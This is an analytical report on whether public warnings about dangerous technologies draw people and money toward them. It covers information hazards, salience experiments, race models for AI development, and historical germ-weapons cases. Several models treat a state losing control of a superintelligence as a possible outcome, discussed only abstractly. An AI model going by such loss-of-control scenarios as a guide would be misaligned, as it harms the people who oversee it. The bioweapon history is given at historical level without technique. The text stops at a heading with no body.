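# Do warnings about a dangerous technology also speed it up?

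## What does it mean for a warning to feed the danger it describes?

In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later became al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote to a colleague that they had noticed biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying publicly that such weapons were easy to make. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces the message and dates the start of the group's weapons programme to the following month.

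People who warn about a technology mostly want to prevent harm, but to explain the danger they usually have to say that the technology would be very powerful and that somebody could really build it. A listener who wants power or profit can use that part of the warning. In this report, a warning's "potency signal" is what it implies about how powerful and how feasible a technology is, whatever else its author wanted to convey. Critics have accused people who warn about weapons and civilian technologies of feeding the danger in this way, and today they most often make the accusation about warnings over artificial intelligence.

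To judge whether a warning has fed the danger, one has to know where the resources went. The capabilities side consists of the people, money and research that make a technology more powerful or more widely available. The safety side consists of the people, money, research and rules that reduce the harm it may do. The two sides are hard to compare because a law has no staff and hardly any budget, and because much work belongs on both sides. For example, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, point out that even a discovery about how a common medicine works could help someone who wants a germ to resist it.

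### Data, ideas and attention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the term refers to a risk, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe, as the research group Convergence Analysis stresses in its guide to the term. Bostrom's definition excludes exaggerated warnings because it covers only true information. The subject here includes them, since they may attract builders just as well as accurate warnings do, or perhaps better.

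Bostrom distinguishes several hazards by what people pass on. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission for a bomb may be enough to guide a well-prepared developer. Seeing that somebody else has built one helps the next builder for much the same reason. An attention hazard comes from pointing at an especially potent idea or fact, even one that is already public. In Bostrom's example, a society concentrates its public debate on defence against viruses, and an enemy who follows the debate may conclude that viruses are more promising weapons than explosives or chemicals.

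Public warnings seldom contain a blueprint, and not many contain a new idea. If they are hazardous, it is mostly as attention hazards.

A warning can do harm even if it only repeats what any library holds. Bostrom's explanation is that there are countless ways of doing harm, and an adversary has to find the effective ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an armed group can think of 1,000 methods of attack, ten of which would work, and has the money to try five. If it picks at random, its chance of hitting at least one of the ten is about 5%. If its enemies then publish a list of the 40 methods that worry them most, and all ten are on it, picking five at random from the list raises that chance to 78%. This is true even though the list contains no instructions and every item on it was already in print. As Bostrom notes, it follows that the better the defenders are at finding their own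 worst weaknesses, the more useful their list is to the other side.

How much the list adds depends on who is searching. A government with its own weapons scientists may not need it at all. Lewis and colleagues make this distinction for biology. If the likely wrongdoers are few and highly skilled, publishing an easy discovery adds little risk, because they have probably made it already or soon will. The risk is greater when there are many unskilled wrongdoers, since most of them might never reach even an easy insight without help.

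Economists and psychologists study a related effect called salience, which is how readily a subject comes to an audience's mind and how much it weighs in their choices. *The Economics of Attention* describes attention as the allocation of a "scarce, rivalrous mental resource", rivalrous because attention given to one matter leaves less for others. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2021), in *Salience*, review evidence that people involuntarily notice whatever is prominent, surprising or in contrast with its surroundings, and then give it too much weight. In their model, the value of an option is a weighted sum of its attributes. Salience inflates the weight on whichever attribute stands out, such as a laptop's design, and the buyer neglects others, such as its price. On their account, even an accurate remark that a company's shares look like Google's in its early days can lead people into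 a bad investment.

Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested whether reminding people of a fact they already know changes their behavior. At a supermarket in northern California, shelf prices left out a 7.375% sales tax that the cashier added at the till. For three weeks in 2006, the researchers hung tags showing the price with tax under some 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants. Sales of those products fell by about 8% relative to products without the tags, nearly as much as if their prices had risen by the amount of the tax. Shoppers mostly knew about the tax already, since the median shopper in a survey correctly said whether a product was taxable in seven cases out of eight.

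Chetty and colleagues concede that the 750 new tags may have discouraged some people from shopping in the aisle. So they also studied beer consumption and state taxes between 1970 and 2003, and found that consumption fell far more after a rise in a tax included in the posted price than after a similar rise in a tax added at the till.

The deodorant experiment makes it believable that pointing out a familiar fact changes what people do. But deodorant is very different from germ weapons, and the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be on generals or investors, who have strong reasons to look for such facts themselves. Bordalo and colleagues note that practice can weaken the pull of salient things (an experienced driver is not usually distracted by someone who appears on the pavement), and a professional investor may be similarly practised at reading articles about world-changing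 machines.

Most of the cases people argue about also differ from Bostrom's theory in motive. His adversary wants to do harm, but many of the listeners who matter for a civilian technology do not. An investor who hears that a machine will be immensely powerful may simply want a share in it, and any harm is a side effect of the field moving faster. Bostrom classes this separately as a development hazard, where progress can have bad consequences whether or not any particular rivals are competing. Officials may see the technology in a competition frame, mainly as a question of who gets it first, or in a caution frame, mainly as something that could harm everyone, including its builders, if built in haste.

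Bostrom's paper catalogues possible harms but does not try to estimate how common or serious they are. He thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist, because ignorance is also dangerous. He grants that thinking about a risk might do more harm than good, and his candid remark that one likes to believe otherwise isn't evidence against that possibility.

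### Absolute, relative and net

Someone who complains that a warning backfired may mean any of these:

- The absolute claim: the warning drew some resources to the capabilities side.
- The relative claim: it drew more to the capabilities side than to the safety side.
- The net claim: it left the world at greater risk.

People conflate the two claims. They usually start with the absolute claim, because a single letter or a founder's recollection can support it, and end with the net claim, because it is the one worth worrying about. A toy example shows why this is a mistake.

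Suppose an industry has 1,000 engineers building a new kind of reactor and 50 working on making it safe. For simplicity, assume that the percentage chance of a serious accident equals the number of builders divided by the number of safety engineers, which gives 20%. A scientist then publishes an alarming book about the reactors. It attracts 100 new builders, who had not realised how powerful the design was, and 30 new safety engineers.

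The absolute claim is true: there are 100 more builders. The relative claim is true as well, at least by headcount. But the risk has gone down, from 20% to just under 14%, so the net claim is false. The safety side was so small to begin with that 30 people made a large difference to it. (In proportion, the builders grew by 10% and the safety engineers by 60%, so anyone who measures growth instead of heads will call the relative claim false. People who make this claim ought to say which they mean, and often they don't.)

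The result depends on the assumption that safety work helps. In the last column below, I drop that assumption and suppose instead that the risk rises and falls with the number of builders.

| What the book brings in | Builders | Safety engineers | Risk if safety work helps | Risk if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No book | 1,000 | 50 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 builders, 30 safety engineers | 1,100 | 80 | 13.75% | 22% |
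| 100 builders, 5 safety engineers | 1,100 | 55 | 20% | 22% |
| 10 builders, 40 safety engineers | 1,010 | 90 | 11.2% | 20.2% |

Under the original rule, the book makes no difference if it brings in five new safety engineers, and it does harm if it brings in fewer. In the bottom row, the book brings in four times as many safety engineers as builders, so the relative claim is false, but the risk still goes up a little if safety work achieves nothing. Nobody can settle the net claim just by counting people or dollars, because it depends on how much one more builder and one more safety worker would each change the risk. Experts disagree about both when a technology is new.

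Real cases involve the same trade-off, but without known numbers. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that they had altered the mousepox virus, a relative of smallpox, and that it now killed vaccinated mice. Lewis and colleagues write that some people thought the paper would help anyone who wanted to defeat the smallpox vaccine, while some experts thought it had helped the security field by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompting work on drugs against the disease. Both groups could be right about the effects they describe, but they have no common scale for comparing the extra danger with the extra protection.

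### What would have happened anyway

All three claims compare what followed a warning with a counterfactual, what would have happened without it. Chetty and colleagues could estimate their counterfactual quite closely because they had sales data for untagged products in the same aisle and for two similar stores in nearby cities. If sales of toiletries had dropped everywhere that month, they would have seen it. Researchers studying a famous warning have no similar world without the warning to use as a comparison.

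The main difficulty in testing the absolute claim is that alarm and investment can share a cause. When a technology starts to work, worried people write about it and eager people put money into it, so both rise together even if neither affects the other. Testimony helps only partly, because accounts differ. Al-Zawahiri attributed al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons to his enemies' public worrying, whereas George Tenet, a former CIA director whom the Combating Terrorism Center also cites, traced it to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway. If Tenet was right, the group might have become interested even without American officials' warnings.

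Testing the relative claim requires estimating how much the industry and safety work would each have grown without the warning, and the two are hard to separate. A bigger industry hires more safety staff anyway, so some of the growth in safety work that seems to come from the warning may come from the industry's growth. The net claim is even harder to test, because it requires estimating how the technology would have turned out without the warning. Perhaps it would have arrived two years later. Whether that delay would have been good depends on what people would have done with the time, and on whether someone else would have given the same warning less carefully in the meantime.

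Withholding information can also do harm. According to Lewis and colleagues, researchers announced in 2013 that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin, which they said existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence for fear of misuse, which severely limited the number of laboratories able to work on a treatment. The secrecy also made it harder to find out how large the danger was. When other laboratories eventually got samples of the organism, their results contradicted the original finding about the antitoxins.

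### The case of artificial intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Bostrom wrote in 2011 that creating an AI whose general reasoning exceeded ours would carry an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects. The AI safety movement is a loose collection of researchers, writers, donors and campaigners who take that possibility seriously and try to make it less likely, some through technical work and others by arguing for regulation or a slower pace. Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Some people have belonged to both the movement and these companies, and several heads of frontier companies have issued warnings of their own. A researcher who joins such a company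 to make its models safer may also make them more useful to customers, so a critic and a defender of the movement can disagree about whether her salary counts as spending on safety or on advancing the technology.

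## How can a warning draw people and money to a technology?

Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, tells a story about trying to make a friend worry about AI. You have to explain that AI could become very powerful within our lifetimes and that building it hastily could be dangerous. You start with the power, because a friend who doesn't believe in it has no reason to care about the danger. But the power is also easier to understand. The friend grasps it before understanding the danger, and sets out to make sure that the right people or countries build powerful AI first.

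Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded work on AI risk. He writes that he has seen something like this happen several times, in cases that mattered, but that he shouldn't give specific examples, so readers can't check his claim.

The friend in the story has adopted the competition frame, which Karnofsky contrasted with the caution frame in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021). People in the caution frame want the major powers to trust each other more, and governments and investors to put less money into AI research. People in the competition frame instead want to speed up whichever companies or countries they trust, and often favour a more adversarial foreign policy. Karnofsky sees merit in both frames, but he fears that people will overrate competition by default.

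He also mentions, but rejects, the view that efforts to raise awareness have so far done more harm than good by increasing investment in AI. Without those efforts, he thinks, almost nobody would know about the major risks and no community would be working on them, which would be worse even if dangerous AI took longer to arrive. He can therefore accept that warnings sent some money to AI capabilities and still reject the claim of net harm. Both he and his opponents rely on guesses about what would have happened without the warnings. He concludes that people should choose their messages more carefully rather than keep quiet.

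### Six routes

The friend responded to the potency signal, which is the simplest way a warning can attract people. An engineer or founder with no settled view of a technology hears a warning, infers that the technology would be powerful and that somebody could build it soon, and starts building it. A warning may even be better evidence of potency than an advertisement, because people discount a salesman's claims about his own machine, while a critic who wants to stop it has no obvious motive to make it sound impressive.

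A warning can draw money through rivalry when officials or executives are already watching a competitor. They infer that whoever gets the technology first could dominate everyone else, and that the competitor has probably read the same warning, so they fund a programme as a precaution. The competitor sees the programme but not the reasoning behind it. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that what one side considers "reasonable hedging" appears to others as aggression. The competitor then funds its own programme, which the first side takes as proof that it was right.

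Karnofsky is especially worried about people in and around governments, above all those in national security. He thinks governments are preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and take much less interest in dangers that threaten every country, such as pandemics. An official with these priorities who hears that AI is dangerous may conclude that his country should build it first.

Karnofsky's friend missed half of the message, but people can also end up building the technology because they believed all of it. A worried engineer may decide that the technology is coming whatever she does, and that it would be better to have a careful person leading its development than a careless one, so she joins or founds a company. If she had thought the technology could be stopped, she might have campaigned against it instead. Recruits like her probably help both to develop the technology and to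 make it safer. Whether the leading AI companies began this way is a historical question.

A warning can also make a field respectable. Professors, editors and heads of research councils may think a subject is for cranks until eminent people say that it frightens them. They then infer that it is at least a serious subject, let students work on it and give it grants. The forum post *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* claims that AI research and warnings about it gain and lose status together. Its example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI catastrophe for many years but got an article in *Time* and a TED talk only after AI had advanced significantly. That is a good example of technical progress making warnings respectable, but it isn't evidence that warnings made AI respectable.

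Investors may take danger as a sign that a technology is powerful. If a machine could overturn the economy, it could presumably also earn a lot of money, and a shareholder can lose no more than he put in. One reader of the *Toxoplasma* post joked that a machine strong enough to kill everybody must be strong enough to make its owners billionaires. But an investor who expects lawsuits, bans or angry customers may respond to the same warning by putting his money elsewhere.

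Backlash differs from the other routes because the listeners need not learn anything about the technology. They already make it, use it or like it, and they infer from the warning that somebody may take it away. So they organise, fund lobbyists and argue for fewer rules than they would have accepted before. In October 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a reply from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The think tank pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion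 of investment, and argued that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It was answering a proposal made in the caution frame with an argument from the competition frame. But a single commentary is not an organised movement, and a free-market think tank might well have opposed new restrictions anyway.

Several of these routes can form a feedback loop. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has written that ideas about AI doom have "to some extent, a symbiotic relationship" with ideas about racing to AGI. Visible racing gives people who warn about AI better evidence and a larger audience, and the racers learn from those warnings how much is at stake. The *Toxoplasma* post grew out of Kulveit's remark. Its author was confident of the individual facts but not that they added up to a true or useful picture.

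Some readers of the post objected that AGI is now a respectable ambition, so profit, power and status will attract people to it even without pessimists' warnings. Another objection was that you can't blame Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity for Hiroshima, and you can't even blame the letter he later signed to President Roosevelt unless you have thought hard about how else events might have gone. Neither objection shows that the routes don't exist, but the first suggests that they mattered more when few people took AGI seriously.

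### A builder's calculation

A small model helps to show which listeners a warning is likely to attract. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. A potential builder goes ahead if

p × [(1 − q) × V − q × L] > c

where p is the chance that her attempt produces the technology, q is the chance of a disaster if it does, V is the prize if there is no disaster, L is what she herself loses in a disaster, and c is the cost of trying. Suppose the prize is 150 and the cost is 10. A disaster would cost society 1,000, but only 50 of that would fall on her.

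| The builder's situation | p | q | L | Value of trying | Does she build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 0.05 | 0 | 50 | 7.5 | No |
| She learns only of the danger | 0.05 | 0.2 | 50 | 5.5 | No |
| She learns only that it is feasible | 0.2 | 0 | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| She learns both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50 | 22 | Yes |
| She learns both and bears the full loss | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1,000 | −16 | No |

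Before the warning, the builder thinks success is unlikely and has not considered disaster. She values the attempt at 7.5, which is less than it costs, so she stays out. The warning persuades her that success is four times as likely as she thought and that one success in five would end in disaster. The attempt is now worth 22 to her, so she goes ahead. Unlike Karnofsky's friend, she has understood the whole warning. The danger put her off somewhat, since the attempt would otherwise have been worth 30 to her, but the better odds of success mattered more.

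If someone already thought that p was 0.2 but had overlooked the danger, the same warning lowers her valuation from 30 to 22. She carries on if her costs are 10 but gives up if they are 25. A warning is therefore riskiest when it reaches capable people who had dismissed the technology, and safest when it reaches people who already know that it is feasible.

In the model, persuading a builder that she would suffer from a disaster too, or passing a law that makes her pay for it, may do more to stop her than persuading her that disaster is somewhat likelier than she thought. A builder who would lose only 50 carries on until she thinks the chance of disaster is at least 50%, while a chance of about 9% is enough to stop one who would lose the full 1,000. At q = 0.2, a builder stays out once her own loss reaches 350. That is more than twice the prize, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns,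 so the threat of damages alone might not be enough. There is a case for warning people who would bear the rest of the loss and can make rules, such as legislators. But legislators also vote on research budgets, and some of them may respond as Karnofsky fears.

So far the model has assumed that a builder loses nothing by staying out, but a builder with a rival sees it differently. Suppose she counts society's whole loss of 1,000 as her own and is sure that if she stays out, a rival will make the same attempt with the same odds. Her expected loss from staying out is then 40 (0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000). Her expected loss from going ahead is 26, which is the 16 from the table plus the 10 she spends. So she builds, despite her concern about the danger. If she believes that her greater care would halve the chance of disaster, her expected loss from going ahead is only 3.

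The worried recruit reasons this way, and her conclusion holds if her premises are true. The doubtful premise is that her attempt would replace the rival's. If the rival goes ahead anyway, she has added a second attempt and perhaps made the rival hurry.

### What the race models find

Economists and political scientists have built more elaborate models of races between several parties. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum. It then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

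A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value that it puts on another team's success depends on the enmity between them, and at the maximum enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. They do this for teams that know nothing about anyone's capability (including their own), for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's. If enmity is at its maximum and capabilities range from 0 to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

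| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. When every team's capability is public, the leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity between teams is lower and cutting corners matters more than skill.

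The information in this model is about who is ahead, not how dangerous the technology is. A warning that a named laboratory is two years from success would provide this information, but an explanation of how a machine might escape control would not. The comparison between two and five teams may be more relevant, because most of the six routes bring in new builders. Extra teams always add to the risk in these examples, but Armstrong and colleagues find that they can reduce it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability.

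In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck by adding a number called decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If luck largely determines the winner, a state gains very little by cutting corners on safety and may as well be careful. If even a tiny lead settles the race, the state has a strong incentive to cut corners. Risk therefore mostly rises with decisiveness.

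Luck also changes their finding about information. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9, the two are equally dangerous at a decisiveness of about 6, where a state with a lead of 0.1 has roughly a 65% chance of winning. Below that level, public knowledge is safer, because weak states can see that they are far behind and stop taking risks.

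Emery-Xu and colleagues think states probably see a race as more decisive when they expect research to move quickly, and caution that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could increase the danger. Frightened forecasters could presumably have the same effect as excited ones if they also say that success is near and the method is known.

They illustrate the model with the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping the United States would see that it was beaten. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The Americans responded by building their own as fast as they could. By 1961, when they learned how wrong the estimate was, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 they had more than 1,000. Khrushchev's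 boast spurred his rival on, but a potency signal can also discourage one. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) cites earlier economic studies in which a firm reveals its progress to make cautious competitors drop out.

Sputnik, the Soviet satellite, went up in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, and anyone could see that it worked. The United States gave its own delayed satellite programme higher priority and launched one about four months later. In the model, a race can start when a rival who seems far ahead makes a doubtful boast or when a rival who is close visibly succeeds, though for different reasons. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe cases in which no race followed, but they have about one example for each combination of conditions, so the history illustrates their model but doesn't test it.

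These two models assume that the competitors are already in the race, so they leave out the decision that matters most for the six routes, which is whether to enter it. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme.

Roussel and colleagues let states choose between racing and pausing, and they treat the harm from a disaster as a variable. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which harms everyone. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the outcome, their formulas imply that each state races whatever the other does if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. If the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value, each pauses whatever the other does. Between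 those two thresholds, both racing and both pausing are stable, and the result depends on whether the states trust each other.

Doubling the uncertainty lowers the upper threshold from 8.9 to about 2.2. Roussel and colleagues conclude that states are more likely to race when they are certain that superintelligence is possible, and more likely to pause when they think that losing control of it would be very harmful. If so, a warning that conveys both beliefs encourages both racing and pausing, much as it did for the lone builder. But their label for the uncertainty is misleading, because somebody always wins the race in the equations. The variable therefore measures luck, as decisiveness does in the earlier model, rather than the chance that nobody can build superintelligence. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for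 the prohibition.

Trust is also central to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good. Further development risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm wants to continue, even if its rival stops, as long as the percentage gain in its profits exceeds the added percentage risk of disaster. In an invented example, another month of work adds 3% to profits and carries a 1% risk of disaster, so the firm continues. It would still continue if a warning convinced it that the risk was 2%. If the warning convinced it that the risk was 4%, it would rather stop, but only if its rival stopped too.

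At that point the firms want the same thing, and their problem is coordination. Fudenberg and Koh begin their paper by noting that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic indicated in January 2026 that they would favour a pause or slowdown if their competitors joined in. In the model, the race ends at a definite limit if each firm sees at once when the other has stopped. If they find out too slowly, both may go on for ever, and disaster is then certain. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be the sort that never stops. This suggests that someone who warns about a technology and also portrays a competitor as reckless may undermine the trust that a pause would need. However, the firms in the model agree on how dangerous the technology is, which real firms often don't.

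Real people may not calculate this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants played a race of at least five rounds. In each round, players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and earned them more right away. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants in the 90% group chose unsafe development about as often as those in the 60% group. Participants' general attitude to risk also did not predict their choices.

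Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after the other player had just done so. The researchers found this in an exploratory analysis, after their planned comparisons showed nothing. Their evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests, since the basic effect of a player's position was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Setbacks in the game also affected only the player who took the risk, unlike the AI disasters that people worry about. But if developers behave at all like these players, telling them that the danger is greater than they thought may do less to slow them down than showing them that a rival has slowed down.

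## Did warnings about weapons start weapons programmes?

People who argue that warnings backfire often cite the history of weapons. Lewis and colleagues give two of the usual examples. They write that when Western countries publicly renounced germ warfare at Geneva in the 1920s, Japan learned that those countries thought germ weapons were useful, and developed its own. They add that American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme. They state both claims as facts, with one citation for each. A more famous example is the letter about atomic bombs that Albert Einstein signed in 1939. All three stories have some basis, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

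### Ishii Shiro and the Geneva Protocol

In June 1925 diplomats in Geneva signed an agreement not to use poison gas or, at Poland's suggestion, germs in war. According to *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus, 2017), German saboteurs had already carried out the first organised state campaign of germ warfare during the First World War.

According to a popular account by Barrett, the Japanese army doctor Ishii Shiro saw the Geneva Protocol's ban on germ warfare as an opportunity, because other countries had thought the weapons bad enough to outlaw. If this is what happened, it is an almost perfect example of an attention hazard, because the Protocol contains no instructions and the people who drafted it wanted to prevent germ warfare.

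Lewis and colleagues cite W. Seth Carus, a specialist in biological weapons at the US National Defense University. His notes on the Protocol and Japan cite two historians, Sheldon Harris and Tsuneishi Keiichi. Tsuneishi studied the Japanese programme for some thirty years. In *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army’s Biological Warfare Program*, Tsuneishi (2005) writes only that "it is said" that the signing of the Protocol first convinced Ishii of the need for biological weapons, a qualification that later writers left out. He does not say who said it, and he cites no letter, diary or memorandum.

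The Japanese authorities destroyed many of their records when they surrendered, so a document may have existed and been lost. The oldest official paper on Ishii's main unit that Tsuneishi knew of dates from April 1936, almost eleven years after the Protocol.

In 1932, with the approval of the army's leaders, Ishii set up a laboratory at the army medical school in Tokyo. The next year he began experiments on people in occupied Manchuria with about ten doctors and a staff of a hundred. By the end of 1939 his network employed 10,045 people. Surviving records document 850 deaths in its experiments up to 1943, and many specialists accept a figure of 3,000 deaths at its main site over the whole war. Carus notes that almost all the known victims of biological warfare were Chinese, mostly civilians, killed in Japanese attacks.

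Yet the weapons disappointed Ishii. In 1941 he reported to a superior that deliberately spreading disease was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". During a campaign in Zhejiang province in 1942, his attacks caused more than 10,000 casualties among Japan's own troops, of whom over 1,700 died, and the army's general staff lost confidence in germ weapons. So if Ishii did conclude from the Protocol that such weapons were potent, he was at best half right.

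Ishii had many other reasons to want a programme. He hoped to raise the standing of army doctors and to build a national medical research network that would outdo the universities. In *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era*, Pilch and Pomper (2022) mention that biological weapons were attractive because they needed no iron, which Japan had trouble obtaining, and were likely to cost far less than conventional arms. Ishii had also spent two years visiting research institutions in America and Europe before he opened his laboratory. The occupation of Manchuria then gave him somewhere to conduct experiments that he and his colleagues knew were inhumane.

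Soviet interest in germ weapons probably predated the Protocol, since British intelligence had been collecting reports of Soviet germ bombs since 1924. Dates alone would also suggest that the treaty prompted the Soviet programme. The Red Army set up a chemical weapons agency in 1925, the year of the Protocol, and its director soon opened a small germ warfare laboratory in Moscow. In 1928, the year the Protocol came into force, the Soviet military leadership secretly ordered a full programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, points instead to recent experience. Russian armies had lost more men to disease than to weapons in three successive wars, and had suffered badly from German gas.

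The Protocol left states free to make and store germ weapons, so Ishii's laboratory did not break it merely by existing. But Zanders (2025) argues in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the Protocol laid the foundations for the complete bans that followed decades later by making chemical and germ warfare illegitimate. Someone who believes the story about Ishii still has to weigh his programme against those bans before concluding that the Protocol did more harm than good.

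### Wickham Steed and the British programme

In July 1934 Henry Wickham Steed, a former editor of *The Times*, published an article about secret German plans for war from the air. He claimed to have documents showing that German agents had used harmless bacteria to study how germs would spread through the underground railways of Paris and London.

British officials took notice and asked leading bacteriologists whether such attacks were feasible. In 1936 the government set up a committee on the subject under Maurice Hankey, one of Britain's most influential civil servants. At first the committee dealt mostly with defence, such as stocks of vaccine and an emergency network of public health laboratories. A small team under the bacteriologist Paul Fildes began developing weapons at Porton Down only in 1940, when the country was already at war. By 1943 it had made five million infected cattle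 cakes to use against German livestock if Germany attacked with germs first, but Britain never used them.

Steed's article probably helped put germ warfare on the official agenda, and its first results were mainly safety measures. Its link to the weapons is much weaker. They came six years later, after war had broken out, and British officials also had older worries, including the reports about Soviet bombs.

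He seems to have been wrong about Germany. Nobody has produced German records that confirm the tests, and Hitler later forbade work on offensive germ weapons, though some research continued. American officials then overestimated Germany too. *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs* calls it ironic that much of the wartime American effort was a response to a perceived German threat, when Japan was far more active. That effort included plans for a factory in Indiana and a 2,000-acre test site on an island off Mississippi. In 1942 Roosevelt and Churchill announced that they would use biological weapons only in retaliation, but their governments began to build up arsenals.

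### Al-Zawahiri's message

Al-Qaeda's programme is unusual because one of its founders wrote down what had drawn his attention to the subject. After the fall of the Taliban, Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. One contained the message to Atif, dated 15 April 1999, in which al-Zawahiri credited the enemy's warnings with alerting him to the subject.

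He had just read most of a book on the subject, and he passed on what he took to be its main lessons. He believed that germ weapons were as destructive as nuclear ones and very hard to defend against. He also attached references he had found through the book, including articles in *Science* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Everything he listed was already in print, so this looks like an attention hazard.

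The programme that he and Atif started that May had a budget of between $2,000 and $4,000. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, they first relied on a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, who travelled in Europe looking for a dangerous strain of anthrax, failed to get one and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, was a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps with a bachelor's degree. He worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it in late 2001, and the Malaysian police arrested him that December. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, concludes that the group appears never to have obtained a pathogen or reached the stage of laboratory work. (An American commission on intelligence took the programme more seriously,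 and reported in 2005 that it had been further ahead than analysts first thought.)

Milton Leitenberg, an arms control specialist, argues that officials who exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism helped to provoke the interest in biological weapons that they feared. In the best-known example, William Cohen, the US defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same quantity of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. American troops or investigators in Afghanistan allegedly found a photograph of him holding the bag. Leitenberg also examines official planning exercises in which terrorists release plague or smallpox. He judges that such weapons were much harder to make than officials implied, and far beyond the ability of any known international terrorist group.

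The evidence for a causal link is fairly good, but it has gaps. Al-Qaeda already had a committee on weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, and Osama bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. Leitenberg himself dates the group's biological work to 1997 or 1998, before al-Zawahiri wrote his message. Cohen's broadcast came in 1997, so it could still have influenced that work, but al-Zawahiri seems to have been explaining, perhaps with hindsight, an interest that the group had already begun to act on. The warnings may have directed the group towards biological weapons without creating its desire for weapons of mass destruction.

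Within four years of September 2001, the United States appropriated almost $30 billion for defence against bioterrorism, more than seven million times the upper figure for al-Qaeda's budget. But this comparison overstates the effect of the warnings, because Congress was reacting mainly to the attacks of 11 September and to the anthrax letters that killed five Americans that autumn. The FBI later concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel thought that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the FBI's conclusion. If the FBI was right, the deadliest germ attack in recent American history came from within American biodefence research. Leitenberg had already complained in 2005 that nobody was properly overseeing the expansion of that research.

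### An American deception

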